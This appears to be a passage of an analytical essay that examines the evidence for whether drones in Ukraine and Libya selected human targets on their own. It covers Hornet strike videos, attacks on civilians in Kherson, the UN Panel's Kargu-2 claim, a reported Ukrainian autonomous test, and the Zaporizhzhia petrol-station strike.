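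The number of operators is also hard to establish from outside. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and attacked several air bases. President Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and as many operators, though an observer who saw only the drones might have guessed that so large an attack had to be automatic. Ukraine says that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, with warheads that armed themselves on detecting a target, UNIAN reports. People had planned the routes, so even this automatic part of the attack is poor evidence that a machine selected the targets.

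Many behaviors that look like swarming can come from a preset plan. Drones can fly in formation, keep their distance from each other, turn at the same point and arrive together without any of them looking for a target. They can also spread out over a row of parked trucks if somebody entered a different position for each drone.

Better evidence comes from drones that divide moving targets among themselves. Suppose five drones approach five trucks driving in different directions. Each drone takes a different truck, and when a soldier shoots down one drone, another immediately turns towards the truck the lost drone was chasing. A preset route can't explain that. If the drones had picked trucks independently and at random, the chance of all five picking different trucks would be 5!/5⁵, or about 4 percent, so some coordination is likely.

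People can also coordinate. Five operators in one room can call out which truck each is taking, and reassigning a truck would probably take them a few seconds. Operators who don't talk may still avoid each other's targets, because each unit has its own section of road, according to the Azov officer in TWZ. The operator of a later drone can also skip a truck that is already burning.

If the drones switch targets faster than people could coordinate, and there are far more drones than operators, software almost certainly assigned the drones to their targets. A person might still have chosen those targets, since one operator could have marked all five trucks and let the software decide which drone attacked which. An investigator would want to see the drones switch to a target that nobody could have marked, such as a sixth truck that drives out of a tunnel during the attack.

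### The red square

Onboard video can show the target being marked, which may seem to settle whether the weapon chose it. In the Hornet videos that Ukrainian units published in 2026, the drone flies along a road, a red square appears around a truck, and the drone dives. Khomenko bases the headline of *Ukraine’s “Hornet” Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own* on one such video from April.

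The square in the video shows only that some program was following that part of the picture. Recognition software may have drawn it around anything that looked like a truck, or the operator may have put it there. It may also be the tracker's lock, which looks the same whether software or the operator set it.

Reporters from FRANCE 24's Observers team examined 13 strike videos and worked out that nine showed strikes more than 80 kilometres behind the front, but they could not establish what part the software played in the decision to strike. Modern Ghana's *Ukraine* carries their account. Perennial Autonomy declined to comment on the piloting system, and the Ukrainian army didn't answer. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told the reporters that the Hornet can select its own target without a connection to the pilot, but that the precise role of AI remains unclear.

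Okunev, who spent several days with a two-man Hornet crew, writes that the operator gives a "confirm" command and places a cursor over the vehicle, after which the software locks on and steers to impact. The Azov officer told TWZ that the drone can recognise and attack a target without an operator, but that his unit's policy is for the operator alone to decide. He also said, less firmly, that a person "usually" takes the final decision. Operator lock-on is the best-supported account of a typical strike by these two units, but it isn't established for any particular video, and other units may use other settings.

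Russian accounts add little. Dmitry Kuzyakin, who heads a Russian drone design centre, said in July that the Americans had left the choice of target entirely to program code (Фещук, 2026, *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*, "An expert explained how American Hornet drones are guided"). In October he called the drone's "smart AI" a myth and said the drone used preset algorithms for navigation and recognition (Lenta.ru, 2026, *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли*, "The myth of 'smart AI' in the Hornet drone dispelled"). Both statements could be true, since a simple preset program can choose a target. Neither report cites code, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* says that the Hornet Russia took apart lacked the software that makes it work.

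The Hornet destroys itself when it hits, so if a unit has the onboard video, the drone must have transmitted it. The video link was therefore working when the red square appeared, and a person could have been watching. This doesn't show that commands could travel the other way, or that the operator was watching. But these clips can't show a Hornet choosing a truck with no connection at all. A clip that stops shortly before impact is normal, because a steep dive can cut the drone's Starlink connection, according to UNIAN.

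An investigator should ask for the uncut recording, including the seconds before the square appears. If squares appear on several vehicles and one of them then changes colour, the software probably proposed the candidates. If a cursor slides across the screen to the truck, a person probably picked it. A missing cursor proves little, because the operator's console may draw the cursor on top of the incoming video, and then only a recording of the console's screen will include it. Editors can also add a square afterwards.

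Russian drivers have started to paint trucks in black and white stripes to confuse the recognition software. This shows what the drivers believe about the Hornet, but it might also make a test possible. If drones attacked striped trucks much less often than plain ones on the same road, and a person could see both equally well, that would suggest that the software influenced which trucks were attacked. The operators might still be making the final choice from the targets the software showed them.

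### Kherson

In Kherson, a city in southern Ukraine across the river from Russian positions, investigators used video to establish that people had chosen the victims. From mid-2024, Russian crews attacked civilians there with small quadcopters, most of them commercial models that dropped grenades. Telegram channels close to the units posted the drones' footage.

The United Nations report *They are hunting us* (2025), by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, draws on interviews with 91 people and more than 300 videos, 124 of which the Commission matched to places. It concludes that drone pilots could see through the camera in real time, select targets and release explosives on them. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) analysed 83 videos and matched witness accounts with footage in eight cases.

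One of those cases is the attack on Anastasia Pavlenko, who was cycling to an appointment on 28 September 2024. She told the researchers that a drone took off from a roof and chased her for nearly 300 metres. One video shows the drone following her for at least 13 seconds before it drops a munition that wounds her. On the same day, a channel had posted a three-second clip of the drone's video feed, filmed by hand from a computer screen. Pavlenko confirmed that both videos showed the attack on her.

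Thirteen seconds is far too long for the timing test to reveal anything, and a live picture shows only that a person could have chosen the target. Other evidence supports human choice. The drones were mostly ordinary models. The Commission recognised the Chinese company DJI's on-screen displays, and Human Rights Watch compared details such as the mini-map and typeface with the manufacturers' examples. As sold, these drones can follow a person the user has marked, but they can't search for someone to attack. A crew would have had to add a computer and recognition software, and nothing in the footage the Commission describes suggests that anyone did.

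The drones' behaviour also fits a person watching and making decisions. In some attacks the drone dropped its explosive only after a car had stopped and its passengers had opened the doors. A programmer could write a rule like that, but it would be a strange addition to software that already attacks cars. The captions also suggest human control, since they call the crews "hunters" and describe any vehicle in a "red zone" as a target. Captions alone would be weak evidence, because someone could write the same words under a strike that the software had chosen.

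Both investigations were meant to establish whether the attackers knew that their victims were civilians, not whether a human or a machine chose them. When an operator watches a woman on a bicycle for 13 seconds and then drops a grenade on her, that shows both that a human chose her and that the operator knew she was a civilian.

The videos cover only some of the attacks, and the attackers decided which to publish. Human Rights Watch documented at least 45 strikes but had no matching video for most of them. For those, the conclusion depends on witnesses and on similarity to the filmed attacks. Relying on that similarity is reasonable when the same crews flew the same drones in the same months. *Intention to kill*, published by Euromaidan Press, reports that the Commission later found the same pattern along a longer stretch of over 300 kilometres. Relying on similarity would be less reasonable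 there if some of the crews flew drones that could choose their own targets. Where there is no footage at all, as with a Ukrainian test in 2024, investigators have to rely on what people said.

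## Claims built on what people said: Libya in 2020 and the Ukrainian test of 2024

Two of the best-known claims that an autonomous weapon attacked people are based on statements. One comes from a few sentences in a United Nations report on Libya, and the other from what a Ukrainian drone maker told journalists. Nobody has published a log, radio recording or video of either reported attack. People who make or study a weapon often know how it works and how it was set, but they don't necessarily know what it hit.

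### What the UN Panel wrote

In April 2019, forces under Khalifa Haftar, who controlled eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the Government of National Accord. Turkey sent that government weapons and advisers, and by early June 2020 government troops had driven Haftar's forces away from the city. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo for the Security Council, described the retreat in paragraph 63 of its *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021).

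According to the Panel, unmanned aircraft "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The Panel called them "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", and gave the Kargu-2 "and other loitering munitions" as examples of autonomous weapons. It said the autonomous weapons had been "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

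The word "or" matters most because, strictly read, the sentence would be true even if the unmanned combat aerial vehicles had hit every convoy and the Kargu-2s had hit nothing. Those vehicles were mainly Bayraktar TB2s, Turkish drones that a crew flies from the ground. The Panel would hardly have named the Kargu-2 if it thought none had hit anything, but it didn't attribute any particular attack to one.

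"Programmed" could describe the software as delivered or the settings a crew chose for those flights. "Without requiring data connectivity" means the drone could work without a data link, but it may still have had one, and an operator could have been watching the video and choosing targets the whole time.

The phrase "fire, forget and find", however, suggests that the Panel was describing more than terminal guidance. A fire-and-forget missile follows a target that a person has already chosen, while "find" means that the weapon also searches for the target. But the Panel used the phrase to describe what the weapon could do.

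The Panel's phrase "remotely engaged" is probably not a sign that people were steering, because the Panel also used "remote air technology" for the whole range of unmanned aircraft on the Tripoli side.

| | What the Panel asserted | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Able to select a target | The autonomous weapons could find and attack targets without a link | Whether this was true of the Kargu-2 in particular, and how anyone knew |
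| Set to do so | Somebody had "programmed" them that way | Whether this means the product as sold or the orders for those flights |
| Did so | Piloted drones or autonomous weapons attacked convoys and troops | Which weapon hit what, and who or what chose it |

Paragraphs 63 and 64 give no date or place for any single Kargu-2 attack, and they identify nobody killed by one. The only "significant casualties" appear in paragraph 64 and are Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems, which the United Arab Emirates had supplied to Haftar. James Vincent's article in The Verge, the best-known correction of the story, which Rešlová reprints, wrongly takes the casualties to be Haftar's troops.

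The date is also less certain than the coverage suggests. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) put the drone's likely use in March 2020. That date seems to come from the start of the offensive, which Tripoli's prime minister announced on 27 March. The Panel placed the attacks on convoys some time later, and its table of embargo violations gives 27 May as the date the Panel identified the Kargu-2.

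The same table includes a Harpy, which the Panel identified on 6 April among the weapons supplied to the Tripoli side. The Harpy finds its own targets by hunting for radars. The Panel credited piloted drones and autonomous weapons together with defeating the Pantsirs, whose radars a Harpy could home in on. The Panel's sentence about programming could therefore be accurate for one of the "other loitering munitions" and wrong for the Kargu-2.

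Harpies can't explain all the Pantsir losses, though. According to the Panel, Pantsirs suffered even when their crews relied on cameras to avoid jamming, and a Harpy can't home in on a radar that is switched off.

### Where the Panel got it

The sentence about programming in paragraph 63, which makes the autonomy claim, has no footnote. The footnote at the end of the paragraph reads "Confidential source", but it belongs to the next sentence, which is about a Turkish jamming system called Koral that neutralised Haftar's drones. A reader could easily take it as the source for the autonomy claim and conclude that the whole story rests on one anonymous person.

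The only sourcing for the autonomy claim is a note on the heading of the whole passage, where the Panel listed confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank papers, its own analysis and social media commentary. The Panel did not say which of these, if any, supported the claim. The claim would be strong evidence of how the drones were set if it came from a Turkish adviser who had set them up, but it would add nothing new if it came from someone who had read the manufacturer's website.

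Annex 30, which the Panel cites for the Kargu-2, doesn't fill this gap. It is a one-page infographic among similar pages on howitzers, rocket launchers and jets that the Panel used to document arms deliveries. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reports that remnants found in Libya came from a Kargu-2. That is good evidence that the drone was in the country, which was all the Panel needed to establish a breach of the embargo.

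The Panel was more careful about strikes it was investigating. An attack at Qasr Bin Ghashir killed 17 civilians on 3 June 2020, and the Panel wrote that its images were not sharp enough to identify the type or origin of the explosives. Even in paragraph 63, it wrote that Tripoli "probably" had Turkish Anka drones, but it did not qualify the autonomy claim. It may have been sure of the claim, or it may have seen the sentence as a technical description that needed no qualification.

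Theatrum Belli's analysis *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* ("Did an autonomous suicide drone kill on its own initiative in Libya") points out that the Panel gathered most of its evidence remotely because of the fighting and the pandemic. It argues that without sensors to intercept the drones' radio traffic, it is hard to see how anyone could assert that they were flying fully autonomously. This is mostly right, but somebody who had loaded the drones' missions would also know, and somebody who had read the files on a wreck might.

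The jamming is also weak evidence that the drones chose their own targets. The Koral system worked against Haftar's drones, so it doesn't show that Tripoli's own drones had lost their links. Haftar had help from the Russian mercenary group Wagner, whose tasks included electronic countermeasures, according to the Panel. If Wagner was jamming Tripoli's drones, their crews had a reason to use a mode that needed no link, but the Panel didn't report that this happened.

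### How the "or" disappeared

The Panel's report attracted little attention for about two months. Then, in late May 2021, New Scientist reported that drones might have attacked people fully autonomously for the first time, and dozens of outlets followed.

Most of the news reports hedged. The New York Times ran the headline *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* and reported that the United Nations declined to comment on the work of its independent experts. Al-Monitor wrote "if confirmed". Live Science also wrote "may have", but about a stronger claim, that a drone had killed soldiers "with no human input". The Panel had not written that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, so Live Science's "may" covered both whether the drone chose its target and whether anyone died.

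Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, went further. In its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, it wrote that the Panel had "revealed" the use of autonomous weapons. It quoted the sentence about convoys but replaced "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or" with an ellipsis, so the quotation attributed the hunting to autonomous weapons alone. The campaign had better support for its statement that no earlier UN report had noted the use of such weapons. Its main argument, that states were not regulating a technology that already existed, also didn't depend on what had happened on a road south of Tripoli.

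A correction came quickly, in an article by Vincent dated 3 June 2021 that Rešlová reprints. Vincent wrote that the Panel had not stated outright that autonomous robots killed people, and that it was unclear whether the attacks took place without a link to an operator. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, told him it was sensible to say the Kargu-2 was "open to being used in an autonomous way", but "we don't necessarily know if it was". McDonald also noted that the fighting had involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which makes it harder to attribute any casualty to one system.

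Kallenborn, whom Vincent also interviewed, thought the Panel's text "heavily implies" that machine learning was used in the attack. He has a point, since people don't usually describe a weapon's programming in the middle of an account of a battle unless they think it mattered in the battle. But McDonald's reading is safer, because the Panel was trying to show how smuggled technology had changed the war, and an impressive description served that purpose whether or not a crew had used every function.

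### What the maker claimed before and after

STM, the Turkish state-owned company that makes the Kargu-2, had advertised the drone's "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" and its use against stationary or moving targets, including people. After the Panel's report became news, Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021) reported STM's denial that the drone could strike autonomously. The company's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed the button.

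STM had an interest in both statements. It was selling the drone, so it had reason to make it sound capable. After a UN panel linked the drone to unsupervised attacks and accused STM's government of breaking an embargo, the company had reason to emphasize human control. Its denial is therefore weak evidence on its own, though not worthless.

The two statements may also both be true. Software that recognises a person and then follows him once an operator has pressed a button would fit both the advertisement and the denial, and it could finish the attack after the link failed. If so, the Kargu-2 was capable of operator lock-on with terminal guidance, and the Panel was right that it didn't need a link, at least in the final part of the attack, and wrong only about "find".

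But STM was describing its product, and the Turkish army or its Libyan partners may have had a version with different software.

Public evidence supports the claims that the Kargu-2 was in Libya and that the Tripoli side probably used it. Whether it could choose its own targets is in dispute, and nobody has shown that it chose one there.

### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

Five years later, a speaker from the side that launched the drones made a much more direct claim. New Scientist reported it on 10 June 2026 in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*. The source was Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

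Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* (2026) ("Pilotless autonomous drones destroy occupiers in Ukraine for the first time") gives most of his account:

1. About two years earlier, a unit launched ten quadcopters towards a section of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, three to five kilometres away.
2. The drones covered the distance in about ten minutes and switched to a mode called "Terminator", in which they searched the area and attacked whatever their recognition software found.
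3. The operators had no video and could not intervene.
4. Afterwards, crews sent piloted drones to inspect the area and found dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

"We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, as glavnoe.in.ua's *No operator and no communication* quotes him.

If this account is accurate, it answers most of the questions that the Libyan case leaves open. The drones could select targets, and somebody set them to do it. Without video, no operator could have marked a soldier on a screen. The drones were also probably not aimed at a fixed point, since the unit reportedly gave them an area to search. So if one of these ten drones hit a soldier, the software almost certainly chose him.

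The retellings differ slightly on whether operators had a link to the drones during the transit. In Glavcom's version, the drones switch to full autonomy at the end of the transit, which might mean that a link existed until then. 24tv.ua's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* (2026) ("Autonomous Ukrainian drone secretly destroyed Russian soldiers") reports that people lost all control at launch. The difference would matter if an operator could have seen the search area before the switch, but Kokhanovskyy's remark that "you cannot see the video" suggests that operators could not.

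### How good a witness he is

Kokhanovskyy is a good witness on what Terminator mode was meant to do, because he builds drones and his "we" suggests that his company supplied the aircraft or the software. But according to glavnoe.in.ua, a military unit carried out the test and he was not present. So he must have learnt from somebody else which mode the crew selected that day and whether every drone was in it.

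His knowledge of the deaths is even more indirect. The pilots of the inspection drones saw bodies on a screen, somebody concluded that the quadcopters had killed them, and Kokhanovskyy heard about it and told journalists two years later. Even if he repeated it all faithfully, he would have passed any mistake by the pilots on to New Scientist.

He also stands to gain from a successful test. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to change its rules against full autonomy and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones, which need a person only at the last step. But he was admitting to something that his government officially doesn't do, at an event that its embassy hosted. He also claimed only "a couple of soldiers, one truck", and someone inventing a success would probably have claimed more.

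That result also doesn't fit very well with his slogan that "everything that it finds" will be dead. Even if one drone hit each soldier and another hit the truck, about seven of the ten are unaccounted for. They may have crashed, found nothing, or attacked a wreck or a bush, or there may have been very little in the area to find. The slogan is a claim about the software's success rate, and nobody counted what the software missed.

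A maker has been the main source in at least one other case. In October 2023, New Scientist reported, relying largely on the company, that Ukrainian Saker Scout drones were attacking targets without human help. Makers are usually more reliable about what their software does than about how often it works.

### Who killed the soldiers

Artillery, mortars, mines and piloted drones were also in use on the front near Chasiv Yar, and any of them could have killed the soldiers or burned the truck. An inspection afterwards could establish only that the soldiers were dead by then. Unless the unit had filmed the same ground shortly before the launch, the bodies and the burned truck may already have been there.

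How much this matters depends on the time between launch and inspection. Suppose other weapons destroyed an average of six vehicles a day in the search area. In two hours they would destroy half a vehicle on average, and the chance that they destroyed at least one would be 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 percent. In 20 minutes the chance would be about 8 percent. None of the accounts gives the actual time between launch and inspection, or the rate at which vehicles were being destroyed there.

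The date is uncertain too. The retellings put the test about two years before June 2026, so around mid-2024, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. But Ukraine's large counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian troops were attacking Chasiv Yar. Kokhanovskyy may have meant a local counterattack, or he may have been off by a year. A wrong date wouldn't make the rest of his account wrong, but without the correct date, nobody can compare his account with Russian casualty reports or the unit's own diary.

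Ten armed drones searched for targets, and later there were dead soldiers and a burnt truck in the area they had searched. The simplest explanation is that the drones did it, and I would not be surprised if they had. But this is an inference, and the published support for it is one man's summary of what other people saw.

### From "a couple" to "two"

The claim became more definite as other outlets repeated it. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) states the killings as fact in its headline, though the article calls the interview "the most compelling evidence yet". Small Wars Journal's June summary changed the "couple" of soldiers to two and said the manufacturer had "confirmed" the deaths. Glavcom wrote of "several" soldiers and described the victims as confirmed.

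*Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, makes the strongest claim, calling the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing deaths in combat. Nobody had confirmed it. The claim came from Kokhanovskyy, and all of these outlets were repeating the same interview, so their articles give only one witness's account.

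Others presented the claim as unconfirmed. UNIAN, relaying Ars Technica, wrote "if this is true" and noted that it was unclear how well the drones chose targets compared with human pilots. Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge, wrote "reportedly" and "if confirmed" in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). He argued that the report matters even unconfirmed, because armies may start adapting to a claim before anyone has confirmed it. That is also a reason to be careful about repeating the claim.

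### What Ukraine says officially

Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Mako thinks it is unlikely to. He says Ukraine officially fields no systems that can select and engage targets without a person. Glavcom reports that the government requires a person to identify and confirm the target but lets AI help at every earlier stage. Kokhanovskyy said the defence ministry's ban on full autonomy in the final phase had kept Terminator mode from wider use. He also said officials were discussing with companies whether to relax the ban.

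Mako describes the rule as a ban on using AI "during the final stage of target interception", which can't be quite right. According to 24tv.ua, Major Danylo Polozhukhno of the 21st Separate Unmanned Systems Regiment, who had no part in the test, said that his unit's drones lock on to targets and steer themselves over the last metres, but that the unit does not use drones that select and hit targets without an operator. So the rule seems to restrict who decides what to hit, not whether software steers the drone.

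Polozhukhno's statement is good evidence about his own regiment, but it doesn't show what another unit did in 2024. A rule that forbids something is also weak evidence that it never happened. Kokhanovskyy's account and the official position can both be true if the test was a single exception.

In September 2026 the defence ministry said that a person makes the decision "to use the technology", according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The ministry probably meant that a person approves each target, but its statement would also cover a commander who switches on Terminator mode and launches ten drones, which then choose whom to attack.

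Soldiers' statements from October 2026 are just as hard to interpret. The summary of Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) ("Ukraine tests AI-based drones") mentions drones that find, follow and destroy targets by themselves, and soldiers who say that people still make the decision to attack. The broadcaster's Ukrainian service used the headline *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* (2026) ("Found it, hit it. Already without an operator"). The soldiers may approve a target that the software has found, or they may approve only the launch. An interviewer could find out by asking what happens if the operator does nothing after the software has found a truck.

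### What would have closed the gaps

The easiest way for the Panel to improve its Libya claim would have been to add a footnote saying, without naming anybody, whether its source for "programmed" had handled the drones, had examined one, or was describing the product. The Panel could also have checked whether the claim came from one of the two think-tank papers, in which case it would have been repeating other analysts rather than confirming what they said.

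To prove an autonomous engagement, investigators would also have needed to identify a specific attack, with a date, a place and a victim or vehicle, and find Kargu-2 fragments there. They would then have needed the drone's files or the ground station's records to learn whether an operator had marked the target. Turkey probably had some of these records or could have obtained them, but the Panel found that Turkey had not given detailed answers even to questions about arms supplies. The next best evidence would have been a statement from one of the Turkish advisers or Libyan operators, especially if it described a particular flight.

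The Ukrainian test needed different evidence, because the account of the settings was already fairly good. The unit could confirm that account with the mission files and the launch record, if it kept them. To connect the drones with the deaths, it needed footage of the area from just before the launch, or footage of the attack from a piloted drone watching at a distance. Mako notes that weapons with no data link may leave no operator logs or video, but another drone could still record them.

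Some of that evidence may still exist. The pilots of the inspection drones must have seen a picture, and any saved recordings would show how the truck was damaged, whether it was still burning, and perhaps a quadcopter's motors or arms lying beside it. As of Kokhanovskyy's interview, nobody had published any.

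## A claim built on wreckage: the Zaporizhzhia petrol station, July 2026

Unlike the first two well-known claims, the third came with wreckage that investigators could take apart. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three people. The Insider names them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August, Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that software had guided the drone, citing Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that had examined the debris.

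According to these sources, people programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it got close, it chose its exact target by itself, "most likely propane tanks", but it crashed into a wall before reaching them.

### The day and the drone

Russia was attacking petrol stations across Ukraine that summer. bne IntelliNews' *Russia hits over 200 Ukrainian petrol stations in June-July campaign* reports that Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor, Regina Kharchenko, counted 54 strikes on stations in her city in the 24 days to 27 July. On 6 July the attacks began in the morning, and Censor.NET reported that one had injured three people.

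The fatal strike came in the afternoon. In Pryamyi's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* (2026), Ivan Fedorov, the head of the region, says that the drone hit the station's grounds and damaged nearby cars. He counted two dead and nine injured, so the third victim probably died later. According to Kramer, the drone hit a wall as it tried to reach the station. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that it failed to clear an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below. Kramer's account is probably right, since Fedorov spoke within hours of the strike and Kramer's sources had weeks to study the debris.

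The drone was a Molniya. Euromaidan Press's *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes the standard model as a cheap plywood aircraft that an operator flies by radio, with a declared range of up to 40 kilometres.

At least two versions have been called "AI Molniya". StateWatch's *“Molniya” with AI* (2025) describes one with "a video tracker marketed as artificial intelligence". A tracker normally follows something a person has marked, so that version fits operator lock-on. The 2026 version has a camera and a computer but no antenna, like the one Beskrestnov had already reported. *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) relayed his warning on 3 July that Russia was now using this version in Zaporizhzhia in large numbers.

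Levytska also recalls his earlier comment that navigation, target search and attack might soon become fully autonomous. By 9 July, after Ukraine had shot down one of these drones over Zaporizhzhia for the first time, Euromaidan Press described all three functions as already autonomous. Neither article mentions recovered code, and the firmer wording seems to be based on the same camera, computer and missing antenna as the cautious wording.

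The drone that Ukraine shot down also had a separate circuit that sets off the charge when somebody opens the top cover, so investigators had to get past it before they could reach the files.

### Where each piece of evidence comes from

Ukrainian examiners reported that the drones had video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the Times report, lists this first among the reasons for thinking the drones were autonomous. The strength of this evidence depends on how thoroughly the drones were examined, as the later argument over flat panels on Molniyas showed. A person could also steer a drone without an antenna through an optical fibre, and Beskrestnov said in early July that Russia was testing a fibre-guided Molniya. But the examiners had intact drones, in which a reel of fibre would be hard to miss.

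Air-defence officials said that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted anything. This observation comes from radio monitoring, so it is a separate check on what the people who examined the wreckage reported. Neither Meduza nor Tom's Hardware says which bands the receivers covered, or whether they picked up ordinary Molniyas from the same direction that day.

The examiners also found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules. Officials showed Times reporters the debris of two drones that had failed to explode. The reporters photographed the modules inside and sent the pictures to Nvidia, which confirmed they were Jetson Orins. This is the best-checked item, because Nvidia had no reason to want its product in a Russian attack drone. It identifies the part but not the software on it, and Russian drones that an operator can fly use the same module.

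The module's files matter more. Officials said the module was unencrypted, so they could read the terrain images the drone used to stay on course. They said they could also read code showing which types of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack, "like propane tanks".

Ukraine had also found similar wrecks before 6 July, with a camera and a small computer but no antenna. This makes it less likely that somebody invented the type afterwards to explain the deaths.

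### Which drone was it?

It is hard to tell which of this evidence comes from the drone that killed three people. Kramer writes that the forensic team examined wreckage from "the deadly strike and others in the city", and that the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack" was not encrypted. About six drones flew in the attacking group, so the chip could have come from one that didn't explode.

The retellings differ on where the Jetson modules came from. Tom's Hardware refers to modules from this attack and from intact test drones, whereas The Insider writes that Ukrainian experts found them in the wreckage of other Russian drones. ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty* ("Russian AI-controlled drone killed three civilians") says the drone survived in unexpectedly good condition. That seems unlikely after an explosion that killed three people, and ČT24 has probably confused the fatal drone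 with the duds the reporters saw. Meduza points out that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the Times article.

If the files came from another drone in the same group, applying them to the fatal one is fairly safe, because one unit probably prepared all six with the same software. A drone recovered weeks later would be weaker evidence, because developers who are still testing a program could have changed it several times by then. The photograph published with Kramer's report shows an investigator with a recovered Molniya on 24 July, 18 days after the strike.

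The evidence has gaps beyond the fatal wreck. Officials described the files to reporters, but the accounts of Kramer, Meduza and Tom's Hardware don't reproduce the code, the list of target types or the terrain images. Only a flight log could show whether the software had detected anything before the drone hit the wall, and Meduza's list of reasons doesn't include one. The only outside checks in these accounts are that reporters saw two drones and Nvidia recognised a part. To confirm what officials said about the files, an independent examiner would have to read them.

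### Grading the evidence

The table grades how well each item fits each account of the fatal strike, on the assumption that the fatal drone matched the others.

| Evidence | Origin | Machine selection | Operator lock-on | Fixed aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No antennas | Ukrainian examiners | Fits well | Fits very badly | Fits well |
| About six drones, no radio signals | Ukrainian air-defence officials | Fits well | Fits badly | Fits well |
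| Jetson Orin modules | Ukrainian examiners, reporters' photographs of two other drones | Fits well | Could fit | Could fit |
| Nvidia's confirmation | Nvidia, from those photographs | Confirms the part only | Confirms the part only | Confirms the part only |
| Terrain images | Ukrainian officials' description | Fits well | Could fit | Fits well |
| Code listing target types | Ukrainian officials' description | Fits well | Could fit | Could fit, if the software only refined the aim |
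| Similar wrecks before 6 July | Ukrainian finds | Fits well | Fits badly | Fits well |
| Impact on a wall | Kramer's sources | Could fit | Could fit | Could fit |

If the examiners are right about the antennas, it is very unlikely that anybody was watching through the camera on 6 July and marking a target. This evidence against operator lock-on matters because, according to Meduza, both sides had until then used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets an operator had already chosen.

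Machine selection and fixed aim are much harder to tell apart. The missing antennas, the radio silence and the terrain images fit both equally well. They are also nearly the same fact observed in three ways, so they shouldn't be counted as independent evidence.

The Nvidia module is weak evidence that the drone chose its own target, since a drone can navigate by camera with a less powerful computer. Only the code is strong evidence, and readers know of it solely through what officials told reporters. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS in Washington, said in Kramer's report that the module "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but the code would be better proof.

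### What the wall can show

The drone burst on a wall. If it had burst on a propane tank, the impact would at least show what it had been heading for, though not who had chosen that target.

A drone that can see the tanks over a roof and flies straight at them will clear the roof, because it follows its line of sight. Suppose a nine-storey block, 27 metres high, stands 60 metres in front of the tanks, which are on the ground. If we treat the block as a thin wall, a drone 120 metres in front of it must be at least 27 × 180 / 60 = 81 metres up to see the tanks. A straight dive from that height would just skim the roof.

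The real drone hit the wall, so it ended its flight below any such line. This could have happened in several ways.

The weapon may still have been navigating by its stored images of the ground, with no view of the tanks. That would fit Kramer's description of it crashing as it "tried to navigate toward a gas station". In that case, the recognition software hadn't yet chosen a target, and three people died because of a navigation error in an attack that people had planned.

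The drone may instead have seen the tanks past the corner of the building and hit the wall while turning, because a winged aircraft needs more room to get around a corner than its camera needs to see past it. The Insider's version, in which the drone failed to manoeuvre around a building, fits this a little better than Tom's Hardware's. A gust could also have pushed the drone down after it had found the tanks. Or the software could have selected the wrong object, mistaking something on the building, such as a water heater on a balcony, for a propane tank and steering into it.

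The height and distances here are invented, but an investigator could measure the real ones. The damage to the wall should show roughly where the drone came from and at what angle. If the tanks were out of sight along that whole approach, the software probably did not choose them on this flight, even if its code allowed it to.

None of these possibilities has the software choosing Bubynets, Svirin or Karpii. They were near a wall that the drone hit.

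### A petrol station or its propane tanks

Even if the drone picked out the tanks before it crashed, a person had sent it to that station. The hardest question in the case is therefore whether the weapon selected a target or only an aim point.

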